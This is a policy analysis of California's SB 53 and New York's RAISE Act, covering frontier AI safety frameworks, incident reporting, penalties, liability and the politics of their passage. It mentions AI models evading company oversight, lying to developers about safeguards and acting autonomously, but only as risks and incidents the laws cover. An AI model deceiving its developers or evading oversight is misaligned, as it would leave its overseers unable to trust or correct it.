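The September amendments, which Wiener and Encode said they had negotiated with Newsom's administration, cut much of this back. A large developer's safety framework now has to describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, rather than give specific detail. The subjects include danger thresholds, measures to reduce risk, the security of unreleased models and the use of outside assessors. The developer must also explain how it deals with the risks of using models internally, including the risk that a model will get around the company's oversight. It must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version and a justification.

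The signed law says more plainly than the July text that developers must follow their own frameworks. The July text required them to "write, implement" and publish a framework. Legislators added the words "comply with", and a company can be penalized solely for breaking its own framework.

For each new or substantially modified frontier model, a large developer must publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how much outsiders took part. It may include this in its system card, a document many companies already publish with a new model. It no longer has to explain why it released the model.

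Developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. For large developers, the ban extends to statements about whether they are following their frameworks. The trade groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce wanted it to cover only intentional falsehoods or, failing that, only intentional or reckless ones. Legislators exempted statements that were made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. This exemption is narrower than the trade groups wanted, because it may not protect a company that believes a false claim but was careless in publishing it.

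A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to OES. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The trade groups objected that a company might not know all the facts within 15 days. But the report needs only a date, a short and plain description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use, and the developer may amend it later. Members of the public can report incidents too. (Legislators also narrowed what counts as an incident.)

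The July text would have made companies publish their assessments of the risk from models they used internally. Under the signed law, they send summaries to OES, which must keep them confidential. The trade groups still thought quarterly reports were unnecessary and worried that criminals or foreign governments might steal them. The worry about theft is reasonable, but the state has a good reason to want the summaries, because a model may be at its most dangerous before release, when the company hasn't yet published a report on it.

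The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The section applies to "a large frontier developer" (Counsel Stack, *California § 22757.15*, 2025). Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but this section does not fine them if they fail to.

In its September analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the new enforcement provisions "much more lenient" than those in SB 1047. SB 53 is more lenient after a disaster, but it may be stricter about a violation that harms and endangers nobody. It sets a fine of up to $1 million for such a violation, whereas SB 1047 reserved its large penalties for harm and imminent danger. The trade groups complained that a company might owe $1 million for a paperwork error. Their case was stronger in September than in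 July, because when legislators removed the $10 million maximum, they also removed the $10,000 limit on innocent mistakes and the 30 days to correct a first one.

### What became of the shutdown duty

The shutdown duty disappeared in two steps. In July the committee required developers only to state in their frameworks whether they could promptly shut down the copies they owned and controlled. It stressed that, unlike SB 1047, the bill did not require them to have that ability, so a developer without it could have complied by saying so.

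The signed law does not require the shutdown disclosure that was in the July version of SB 53. A framework must cover "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents", but a company can write about this without mentioning shutdown. The committee's September list of how legislators had narrowed the bill includes simpler disclosure requirements but does not mention the removal of this one. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, a law firm's summary, describes SB 53 as narrower than earlier proposals that would have mandated a "kill switch". SB 1047 would have mandated one, but the July version of SB 53 required only the disclosure.

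Removing the disclosure relieved companies of very little. They would have had to publish only whether they could shut down a model, which they ought to know anyway, and models that anyone could download were exempt. Officials dealing with a dangerous model would want that information beforehand. A company may still promise in its framework to maintain the ability to shut down its models, and the law will then require it to keep that promise.

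### Why liability went

SB 1047 already required developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report incidents, although Wiener and others often describe SB 53 as a transparency law that replaced a liability law. In SB 53, Wiener added public reports on each model, the 24-hour deadline, regular summaries on internal use and a way for the public to report incidents. Otherwise, he loosened SB 1047's disclosure requirements, making the ordinary reporting deadline five times as long, and removed the bill's other provisions.

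The veto message does not explain that choice. If Wiener had worked from the letter alone, he would have changed how the bill selected models and kept some severe consequences, but he did nearly the opposite. In its September analysis, the committee quoted Newsom's sentence about severe consequences and reported that the maximum penalty had fallen from $10 million to $1 million. Newsom's administration helped negotiate those amendments and may have privately asked for things that were not in his letter, but nobody has published a record of the talks.

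The governor's experts said almost nothing about liability in their report and had not advised Wiener to drop it, but the sponsors relied partly on the report to argue for SB 53. The Secure AI Project and its allies wrote to the committee that the bill carried out four of the report's recommendations, and matched each one to a section of the bill. They also called its demands on large companies "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". If Wiener had restored liability, he could not have cited the experts in support of it, and the sponsors could not have called the bill minimal.

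Wiener and Sneha Revanur of Encode gave the best explanation afterwards, that liability had proved politically unworkable. The industry's letters support them only in part, because the industry kept arguing about liability after Wiener had dropped it. In July the trade groups thanked Wiener for his effort on "transparency and liability" compared with SB 1047, but asked him to make clear that a developer would not be liable for other people's modifications to its model. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, complained that companies might face "liability or investigation" over what a model might enable rather than what it had done.

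Anthropic, which supported SB 53, gave a different reason for preferring it, praising its reliance on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047. That phrase fits SB 1047's shutdown duty, which required companies to have a specific capability, but not its duty of reasonable care, which let companies choose their precautions and held them responsible for the choice.

By September, with SB 53 awaiting Newsom's decision, Senator Scott Wiener's office was promoting the bill by saying that it "does not impose any new liability for harms caused by AI systems". The word "new" matters because some liability already existed.

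### What ordinary tort law still covers

SB 53 left AI companies open to lawsuits under existing law. The July text stated that the bill's duties did not limit anyone's rights or remedies under that law, which includes the tort duty of reasonable care that Scott Kohler and Ian Klaus had pointed out in 2024.

Suppose a terrorist uses a model from a company with $10 billion in annual revenue to make a pathogen that kills 200 people. The company had promised in its framework to test every model for this danger, but it skipped the test to meet a release date. Under SB 53, the Attorney General could seek up to $1 million for the broken promise, which is 0.01% of the company's annual revenue. If the company had also broken other rules, the total would depend on how many separate violations a court found. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have sought up to $30 million for a first violation,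 plus damages.

The victims' families could sue for negligence in either case. They would have to prove that the company owed them a duty of care, that it was careless and that its carelessness caused the deaths. Causation would probably be the hardest to prove, because the company would argue that the terrorist was to blame and could have found the same information elsewhere. But courts sometimes hold a business responsible for failing to guard against someone else's crime, particularly one it should have foreseen.

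SB 53 may help the families here. A company that has published an assessment of how its model might assist a biological attack can hardly claim that such an attack was unforeseeable. Its framework would show what precautions it thought necessary, and the families could point to the ones it skipped. The legislature also wrote in the law's findings that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". This creates no duty, but a lawyer could cite it to show that the legislature did not see disclosure as a substitute for care. However, companies may foresee these lawsuits and publish less.

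Ordinary tort law leaves two gaps that SB 1047 would have narrowed. The bill would have let the state sue on the public's behalf, which matters because individual families might lack the money or evidence to sue a large company. More importantly, the state could have gone to court before anybody died. Negligence law mostly compensates people after an injury, and SB 53 gives the Attorney General no power to stop the release of a dangerous model. To stop one, the state would have to try older and less certain legal theories such as public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers a whole community.

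The second gap matters more because the potential harms are so large. A pandemic could easily cost more than any AI company is worth, and then neither the families nor the Attorney General could recover most of the loss. A right to damages may still make a company more careful, but only up to the value of what it has to lose. The ban on unreasonable releases and the power to seek an injunction did not depend on the company's ability to pay. Debate about SB 1047 concentrated on liability, but these two provisions were probably the more valuable part of what Wiener gave up.

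### Whether the trade was worth making

Supporters of SB 53 argue that it makes voluntary promises legally binding. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all committed to safety testing, but before SB 53 no state law specifically required them to keep those commitments. Anthropic wrote to the legislature that, without the bill, companies with increasingly powerful models might weaken their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in a statement released by Wiener's office that AI companies faced fewer legal requirements than sandwich shops.

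SB 53 makes companies' safety promises enforceable, which is an improvement over having no law. But Wiener did not gain this by dropping liability, because SB 1047 would also have required companies to follow their frameworks. SB 53 also does not prevent the competitive weakening of standards that Anthropic described. A company can lower its standards and still comply with the law if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. But it can no longer do so quietly, and it may be reluctant to explain to its customers and staff why it is taking less care.

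The committee acknowledged that SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards". SB 1047 would have required a company's framework to amount to reasonable care and to set requirements objective enough for an outsider to tell whether the company had met them. SB 53 largely lets companies decide what to promise, so a company that promises less has less to be punished for. If the company in the example had promised only to "consider" testing for biological dangers, skipping the test might not have broken any rule.

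Two features of the law make this less serious. A large developer's framework must cover all ten subjects, so the developer cannot leave out an awkward one. The framework must also describe how it incorporates recognised standards, so if experts agree on better practices, a company that ignores them will have to make that fairly obvious. Both features help only if someone reads the frameworks critically and the company cares about the criticism.

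The trade groups defended vagueness on other grounds. They argued that a company should not have to keep using an outdated safeguard merely because it had published it. They also argued that describing security in detail would help attackers, as if a bank published a plan of its cameras and its guards' routines. That is a good reason to keep security details secret, but the July text already allowed companies to withhold them. The argument about outdated safeguards is weaker, since a company could change its framework as long as it explained why.

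The case for the trade also relies on what the state will learn. Wiener's office pointed out that the European Union's AI Act makes companies give their safety plans to a government agency in private, while SB 53 makes them publish less detailed ones. In the office's example of a reportable incident, a company must tell OES if it catches its system lying about how well its safeguards work and the lie materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. From 2027, OES must send the legislature and the governor a yearly summary of incidents without company names. These summaries might persuade legislators to restore some of what they removed, but will not show them which company's framework failed.

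Supporters of the remaining argument, that a weaker law is better than none, can point out that SB 53 became law and SB 1047 did not. This shows that the smaller bill was enough to win Newsom's signature, but not that Wiener had to make every concession he made. He never sent Newsom a bill that changed the threshold and kept the duty of reasonable care, or one that combined disclosure with a power to stop the most dangerous releases. He had good reason to expect a fight over either, and another veto would have left California without a law for at least another year. Dropping the shutdown disclosure is harder to explain this way, because the requirement would have cost companies almost nothing and the trade groups' letters to the committee did not single it out for criticism.

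## Why Newsom signed the second bill

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. There is some evidence for each of five competing explanations. The bill's new content may have met his objections to SB 1047. It may have mattered more that the bill carried out the recommendations of a report he had commissioned, or that his staff had negotiated the final text. Industry opposition had also softened, and the debate in Congress over banning state AI laws had changed the politics. The table gives the dates of the main events of 2025.

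| Date | Event | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 17 June | Newsom's experts publish their final report | Commissioned report |
| 1 July | The US Senate votes 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws | Politics |
| 8 July | Wiener adds disclosure duties based on the report | Content, commissioned report |
| 11 August | OpenAI asks Newsom to accept compliance with other rules instead | None; industry was still pushing back |
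| 29 August and 5 September | Legislators narrow the bill | Content, negotiation |
| 8 September | Anthropic endorses the bill | Softer opposition |
| 11 September | Wiener and Encode describe talks with Newsom's administration; trade groups keep their objections but thank Wiener | Negotiation, softer opposition |
| 16 September | Senator Ted Cruz says the ban is still alive | Politics |
| 24 September | Newsom hints that he will sign | Negotiation, politics |

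### What Newsom said

Newsom hinted at his decision on stage with Bill Clinton in New York, saying that a bill on his desk "strikes the right balance". His office would not say which bill he meant, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Gov. Newsom Endorses More Oversight of AI Sector* (2025), and the legislature had just sent him 11 bills on AI. But *Newsom suggests he will sign major California AI bill* (2025) reported that he also mentioned his work with Fei-Fei Li, which suggested he meant SB 53. He said his side had worked with industry but "didn't submit to industry".

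Newsom gave three main reasons for signing in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025). The law would help the state respond to critical safety incidents. It built on his experts' report, which he called "a roadmap to regulate frontier AI prudently and proactively". It could also serve as a blueprint for other governments while the country had no national standards. If Congress later adopted standards at least as protective, he wanted the legislature to align the state's rules with them.

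In his signing message, Newsom did not mention SB 1047, small models or high-risk deployment, or explain how the new bill answered his earlier objections. The omission proves little. Micheli (2025) explains in *2025 Session Governor Bill Signing Messages* that the California Constitution provides for veto messages but not for signing messages, which governors write by custom and which are not binding.

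One of Newsom's reasons for supporting the second bill is hard to reconcile with his veto message. In 2024 he warned that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". In 2025 he praised a law with the same compute threshold as SB 1047 because it would give Californians "greater confidence" that companies were developing and deploying frontier models responsibly. He could distinguish confidence in frontier models from confidence in AI generally, but that distinction also applied to SB 1047.

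### Whether the content met his objections

MultiState's *California's Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* (2025) makes the most direct case that Wiener wrote the new bill to answer the veto. It says he required basic reports from every frontier developer because Newsom had worried about risk from small developers. But Newsom's complaint was about small models, and the requirement covers small companies that train very large ones.

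The bill's lighter duties fit Newsom's other complaint better. He had objected to imposing "stringent standards" on harmless uses of a large model, and a duty to publish a safety plan is less stringent than a ban on unreasonably risky releases. Adam Billen, Encode's vice president of public policy, gave a similar explanation for the law's passage. *California's new AI safety law* (2025) quotes him as saying on a podcast that week that policymakers knew "there is a way to pass legislation that genuinely does protect innovation". Billen had helped sponsor the bill, so he had an interest in presenting it as proof of this.

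Dean Ball's view is better evidence because he had opposed SB 1047 and had since advised the Trump White House on AI. Before Newsom decided, Ball told Transformer he was about 75 per cent confident that SB 53 would become law by the end of September. In TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*, he called the bill a "victory for reasonable voices". If a prominent critic of the first bill could find the second one reasonable, Newsom could have too, even if the pressure on him had not changed.

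### The report he had commissioned

The Office of the Governor of California relied heavily on the experts' report when it announced the signing. Its announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), calls the law "responsive to the recommendations in the report" and includes a joint endorsement from the three experts who led the work. They wrote, a little more cautiously, that the law "moves us towards" the principles they had set out.

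This fits the strategy Wiener's supporters adopted after the veto, which was to make a second refusal embarrassing. Anthropic (2025) used the report in the same way when it endorsed the bill, and so did the bill's sponsors. Economic Security Project's *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing California as Global Leader* (2025) introduces the law as following the recommendations of Newsom's own experts.

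But Newsom could also have used the report to justify vetoing SB 53. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) quoted it against the bill in a joint letter, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced. They cited its warning against using size to decide which companies to regulate. They also used its advice about being careful when disclosing specific vulnerabilities to attack the requirement that companies send the state reports on internal models. That was a stretch, since those reports are confidential summaries. Newsom could still have borrowed the letter's argument and told Wiener to follow the experts more closely.

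The final bill also followed the report less closely than the July version, because legislators removed the outside audits. So Newsom could easily defend signing the bill by pointing to the report, but he did not insist on everything the report recommended.

### The negotiations with his office

At the hearing on 11 September, Wiener and Billen both described the talks with Newsom's administration, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Billen said the resulting amendments dealt with good-faith concerns about the rules for large developers and brought the bill closer to the experts' recommendations. After the signing, Wiener thanked Newsom for "working with us to refine the legislation".

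The negotiations are the best predictor of Newsom's signature, because a governor is unlikely to veto a text his staff have just negotiated. They don't fully explain it, though, because his office must have had some reason to negotiate. It might have liked the bill's approach, felt committed by the report or seen a political advantage. Also, the main evidence that 2024 was different is Wiener's complaint that the governor's office had not shared its objections in time.

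Nobody has said publicly which changes Newsom's staff requested. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line* reports that SB 53 went to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations with 260 other bills. The committee decides in private which bills reach the floor, and it released SB 53 on 29 August with an amendment that weakened it. More cuts followed on 5 September. Erik Mebust, Wiener's communications director, told the newspaper that the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Asked who had proposed particular edits, a spokesperson said the senator's staff were "unable to answer these questions".

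The privacy committee's analysis says legislators narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Billen had emphasised concerns raised in good faith and the experts' advice. Each may be accurate for different amendments. Adding duties for smaller developers brought the bill closer to what Newsom had said in 2024, but cutting the maximum penalty did not.

### Companies and trade groups

San Francisco Public Press counted 165 companies and organisations that had registered opposition to SB 1047. In September 2025, the committee listed nine opponents of SB 53. The Business Software Association, the Chamber of Progress, the Consumer Technology Association, the Los Angeles County Business Federation and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA, TechNet and the Insights Association opposed it unless Wiener made further changes. The committee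 warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions, because the latest amendments were less than a week old.

The tone of the testimony had also changed. At the hearing, the Chamber of Commerce's lobbyist said she would keep her testimony "very brief", thanked Wiener for his work and referred the members to her letter. Three other trade groups said they shared her position. The committee then approved the bill 12 to 1.

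Diane Dixon, the committee's vice chair, asked Wiener why the large platforms had not taken a position. He said he couldn't speak for them and that "they weren't here today". Most of the companies with the most at stake had left the public argument to their trade associations.

Anthropic was the exception, sending a lobbyist to the hearing to support the bill, which it had endorsed three days earlier. KQED's *SF's Anthropic backs California AI safety bill after Newsom vetoed 1st attempt* described it as the first large AI company to back SB 53 and suggested that its support might help persuade Newsom. The company had been more guarded about SB 1047, but Mebust said it gave Wiener's office technical help with SB 53. In its letter to the legislature, Anthropic wrote that the bill would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed, and would hold them all to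 the same standard. Anthropic would therefore have to change little, and it would benefit if the law forced less careful rivals to spend more on safety.

Before the signing, Meta said SB 53 was a step towards balanced regulation but could be improved. After the signing, it called the law "a positive step", according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Google took no public position.

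On 11 August OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom to treat a company as complying with California's requirements if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, doubted that OpenAI cared about consistency between governments and suspected that it just wanted fewer bills.

OpenAI got a small part of what it wanted. Under the signed law, OES may accept compliance with a federal rule in place of the state's incident reports, if the federal rule is at least as strict. The provision does not cover the European code or excuse a company from publishing a safety framework. Newsom singled out the provision in his signing message as "a compliance pathway", and OpenAI said it was pleased that California had created a "critical path toward harmonization with the federal government".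 Nobody has shown that Lehane's letter led to the provision.

Public statements probably understate how much the industry disliked the bill. Transformer heard that companies were complaining mostly in Wiener's office rather than in opinion articles. They objected to needless paperwork, exposed trade secrets and conflicting state laws. Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* that CCIA and the Chamber of Progress urged Newsom to veto the bill, although their members included some of the companies that later spoke well of it.

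The industry was also preparing to spend heavily on elections. In August Meta set up a super PAC to oppose AI regulation in California. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, backed another with a similar aim. James Steyer, the founder of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, thought this kind of money would matter to Newsom. "He needs money from the tech industry," he told the Sacramento Bee.

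If Steyer was right, Newsom took some risk in signing, but much less than he would have a year earlier. Andreessen Horowitz now said SB 53 included "some thoughtful provisions" for start-ups. Its head of government affairs, Collin McCune, still objected that the law regulated how companies develop AI, and feared it would entrench the biggest ones.

Less opposition could also have helped for a reason unrelated to donors. A governor might avoid signing a bill during an uproar simply because half the people involved will blame him for the result whatever he does. Wiener told Frazier and colleagues that Newsom had described SB 1047 as creating "its own weather system". SB 53 caused no such uproar.

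### The federal moratorium

A week after the US Senate rejected the ten-year ban on state AI laws, Wiener added disclosure requirements to SB 53. If Congress had passed the ban, California might not have been able to enforce them. Encode had led a coalition of more than 200 organisations against the ban, according to All Global News' *California AI Law*, and Billen warned that the fight was continuing.

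Newsom had good reason to sign SB 53. In mid-September, while the bill was on his desk, Ted Cruz said a moratorium on state AI laws was still possible, and the director of the White House science office endorsed Cruz's plan. On the same day, Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced a bill to impose a moratorium.

Newsom justified state action by pointing to federal inaction. At the Clinton event he called California an "innovator in the absence of federal leadership", ArcaMax reported, and his office said when announcing the signing that SB 53 fills a gap left by the federal government. *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025) pointed out that signing could also distinguish Newsom, a likely presidential candidate in 2028, from President Trump, whose administration wanted faster AI development.

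But the same facts are consistent with a sincere change of judgement. Newsom had already said in his veto message that he was open to California acting alone if Congress did not act. A year later, Congress had still not acted, and some of its members wanted to stop the states from acting. He could have signed SB 53 for its political value and still been consistent with his veto message.

Other governors also had no federal law to rely on, yet several resisted AI bills. According to MultiState, Ned Lamont's opposition stopped legislation in Connecticut, Glenn Youngkin vetoed a bill in Virginia, and Colorado delayed a law its governor had signed reluctantly. Those measures differed from SB 53, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that federal inaction alone was not enough to make a governor sign.

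The debate in Congress may also have weakened the opposition. A company that hopes for a federal law overriding California's has less reason to spend money and risk goodwill fighting a bill in Sacramento. McCune criticized SB 53, then welcomed talks with the House and Senate about a federal standard. This is only a guess about the companies' motives, but it would help explain why they objected so quietly to a law they disliked.

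### What the signature says about the pretext view

Newsom signed a law on frontier AI while trade groups were asking him to refuse it. This disproves the most pessimistic conclusion SB 1047's supporters could have drawn from his veto, that he would never accept such a law. Teri Olle, who had blamed the veto on the industry's money, applauded his "leadership on this critical issue".

Newsom's signing of SB 53 does not disprove the narrower claim that his stated reasons in 2024 were a cover for yielding to pressure. SB 53 was less comprehensive than SB 1047, so it did not test Kelsey Piper's prediction. The campaign against it was also less fierce than the one in 2024, since one leading developer supported the bill and others responded mildly.

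SB 53 kept a compute threshold, which suggests that Newsom's objection to selecting models by size was not decisive. He may have minded the threshold mainly because it triggered heavy duties under SB 1047, though people who think he was insincere will see its return as confirmation. Either way, Wiener was right not to treat the objection as a condition that SB 53 had to meet, because extending the bill to small models would probably have revived the opposition of the start-ups and investors who had fought SB 1047.

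The negotiations are a better clue to what mattered to Newsom. His staff took part, and the resulting bill had lower penalties but still did not cover small models. He seems to have cared more about the burden on companies than about the models the law would miss. Worry about either California's economy or his donors could explain this.

The order of events doesn't show how much each explanation contributed. The same amendments that reduced SB 53's requirements came partly from talks with Newsom's office, and Anthropic announced its support three days after the last of them. Separating the effect of content from that of pressure would require knowing whether Newsom would have signed SB 53 if the industry had fought it as it fought SB 1047, or SB 1047 if his own experts and a leading AI company had endorsed it. His goodwill towards Wiener may also have played a part. Wiener told Frazier and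 colleagues that 2025 was the first year in which the governor had signed every one of his bills.

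## New York's RAISE Act and the lesson its authors drew

After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, New York legislators who wanted a similar law had to decide what had gone wrong with it. Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the State Assembly with a master's degree in computer science, had a draft by January 2025. He and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored it as the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. Their bill kept much more of SB 1047 than Wiener's SB 53 did, including the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. Both houses passed it in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul then had most of the text replaced with language from SB 53.

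### What Bores changed

Bores told MIT Technology Review that "parts of the criticism" of SB 1047 "were in good faith and could make improvements" (Government Technology republished the article as *N.Y. State Bill Could Revive Dead California AI Bill*). His bill left out SB 1047's Board of Frontier Models, public computing cluster and requirement to be able to shut a model down. He told Pluribus News, in *N.Y. lawmaker set to unveil AI safety bill*, that he had removed the most controversial provisions, exempted universities and given smaller companies more protection. He called the result "simplified and streamlined" but said it addressed the same problem.

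Bores also made two cuts that neither article mentions. The RAISE Act did not let the state sue for damages after a disaster or require computing companies to check who their customers were. He had a separate bill to hold companies strictly liable for harm. Dean Ball had advised SB 1047's supporters to split it up in much this way, though he probably would not have chosen strict liability as one of the pieces.

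Like Wiener, Bores was responding more to SB 1047's opponents than to the veto message. His bill changed little of what Newsom had criticised, and it used the same thresholds as SB 1047, 10^26 operations and $100 million. Before he published it, a spokesperson for Hugging Face, a company that hosts downloadable models, made nearly the same complaint as Newsom, saying that regulation should focus on "specific applications rather than broad model categories".

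Bores did not try to meet Newsom's standard of evidence either. In his memorandum on the bill, which Pluribus News quoted, he warned of "massive cyber attacks, or even human extinction". He cited a survey in which between a third and a half of top AI researchers saw a 10 per cent chance of an AI system going rogue and endangering humanity. A similar survey had not helped Wiener persuade Newsom, but Bores needed to persuade New York's governor instead. He called the bill the "bare minimum that New Yorkers expect" and pointed out that the state already regulates daycare centres.

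He did partly answer the objection about small models, because his bill covered those distilled from larger ones. SB 53 has no such rule.

### Three versions of the bill

The table compares three versions of the RAISE Act: the bill Bores introduced (New York State Assembly, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025), the June text (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025) and the final text (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). Hochul signed the June text in December 2025 and the final one in March 2026.

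| Subject | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed, June 2025 | Amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million of compute, and any model distilled from one | The same, but a distilled model only if its compute cost over $5 million | General-purpose models trained with over 10^26 operations |
| Developers with full duties | Over $100 million spent on compute for frontier models | The same | Over $500 million in revenue the previous year |
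| Release despite unreasonable risk | Banned | Banned | No ban |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if death or serious injury is imminent |
| What counts as an incident | Theft of a model, failed controls, unauthorised use or unrequested autonomous behaviour, if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | The same, plus any known critical harm | Harm from a catastrophic risk; theft or loss of control that causes death or injury; deception of the developer that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk |
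| Outside audits | Every year | None | None |
| Whistleblower protections | Yes | None | None |
| Highest penalty | 5 per cent of compute cost, then 15 per cent | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The legislature had already weakened the bill before Hochul received it. An intermediate State Senate draft has the fixed penalties but still includes audits and whistleblower protections, so the legislature removed those last. The June version also dropped the requirement that a company new to frontier AI write a safety framework before it began training.

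Whether the fixed maximum penalties were higher or lower than the original percentage-based ones depended on how much a developer had spent on training compute, with the two equal at $200 million. The $10 billion company in the earlier examples, which spent about $300 million, would have faced at most $15 million for a first violation under the March text and $10 million under the June one. As training costs rise into the billions, a fixed maximum becomes a smaller share of them.

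A less visible change concerned harm done by someone other than the developer. Under the March text, a terrorist's attack counted as resulting from the developer's activities if they had made the attack substantially easier or more likely. By June, the developer's activities also had to be a substantial factor in the harm, and the attack had to be a foreseeable and probable consequence that the developer could reasonably have prevented. This narrowed the release ban without changing its wording, because the ban applied only to critical harms for which the developer was responsible.

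The distillation rule also became narrower. If the $10 billion company had distilled its largest model into one trained with 10^24 operations for about $1 million, the March text would have covered the smaller model. The June text would not, because the smaller model cost less than $5 million. Neither version would have covered a small rival that did the same distillation, since both applied only to companies that had spent $100 million. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) similarly describes the rule as extending coverage to smaller models while the cost test narrows the range of developers.

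Even so, the June bill kept SB 1047's main provisions for preventing a disaster. It required developers to put appropriate safeguards in place and barred them from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a kind of ban Wiener never put in SB 53. As under SB 1047, the ban covered most uses inside the company, and the Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction.

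California kept some other provisions longer than New York did. New York's legislators had dropped outside audits by June. A California committee added them to SB 53 the next month, but California's legislators removed them in September. California also kept whistleblower protections, which New York left out. In *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) suggest that New York did so because its existing whistleblower law may already apply.

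### Governor Hochul's rewrite

The Senate passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025 by a near-unanimous vote, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. In his statement that day, *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (2025), Gounardes compared the bill to car safety, asking whether parents would let a child ride without a seatbelt or airbags. The comparison suited a bill that required safeguards, but it suits a disclosure law less well, because such a law would only require a carmaker to say what safety equipment it had fitted.

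A New York governor has more room than a California governor to bargain over a bill after it passes. MultiState explains that the legislature by tradition does not send a bill to the governor until she asks for it, which can be at the end of the year. The governor can also negotiate "chapter amendments", changes that legislators agree to pass after she signs the original bill. Bores and Gounardes could therefore pass a strong bill and still save part of it if Hochul objected, a chance Wiener did not have in 2024. But the system also gave Hochul, and anyone lobbying her, six months to seek changes to a bill the legislature had already approved.

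During those months Newsom signed SB 53. Bores and Gounardes welcomed it in a joint statement, *Sen. Gounardes and AM Bores* (New York State Senate, 2025), which said their own bill, "like California's new law", did "a simple, crucial thing". They were trying to make their bill look safe to sign, but if the two measures did the same thing, Hochul could reasonably ask why New York's needed different wording.

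In December, Hochul proposed replacing the RAISE Act's text with language almost identical to California's SB 53, according to people who had seen the document, cited in Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Legislators then negotiated some stronger measures back in, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December on condition that legislators pass the agreed changes.

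Hochul gave a reason for the shift in her signing memorandum, although Phillips-Robins and Singer write that she gave no public explanation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her as writing that the bill would impose broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity". That is a fair criticism of the release ban, because the legislature had not defined an unreasonable risk, but it does not explain why the maximum penalty for a first violation fell by 90%. Phillips-Robins and Singer suggest that SB 53's approach seemed less vulnerable to an industry backlash.

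The legislators did win several provisions that go further than California's law. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, and the penalty for a repeat violation can reach $3 million instead of $1 million. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law, and the largest developers must register with it, disclose their main owners and pay its costs. The office can also write rules, including new requirements to report or publish information.

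The two states also differ slightly in what companies must publish. New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each of the ten subjects, while California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* nevertheless calls the required frameworks identical. A court might give the difference no weight, but a regulator who wanted fuller answers could use it.

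The shorter deadline matters less than it seems, because New York also adopted California's narrower definition of an incident. Suppose thieves copy a frontier model's weights and nobody has yet been hurt. The June text would have required the developer to tell the state within 72 hours if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Under the amended text, the theft alone is not a critical safety incident, so the developer would not have to report it.

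The California text is broader in two other ways than the June bill it replaced. It counts a risk as catastrophic if more than 50 people might die or be seriously injured, whereas the June bill's threshold was 100. It also adds SB 53's lighter duties for smaller frontier developers. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) has new findings, most of them from SB 53, about building a "robust and transparent evidence environment". Bores's memorandum had argued from the chance of extinction, but the official case for the law is now the one that Newsom's experts had made for disclosure.

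### A common standard or a ceiling

Phillips-Robins and Singer make the best case that the alignment was good. Singer helped lead the writing of the expert report for Newsom, so he had some stake in its success. They argue that two large states now have the same basic rules for frontier models, which weakens the claim that Congress must step in to prevent a confusing patchwork of state laws. They also report that legislators in Michigan and Utah have introduced bills that overlap with SB 53. Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group, also praised the alignment, saying it made expectations clearer for companies operating across state lines.

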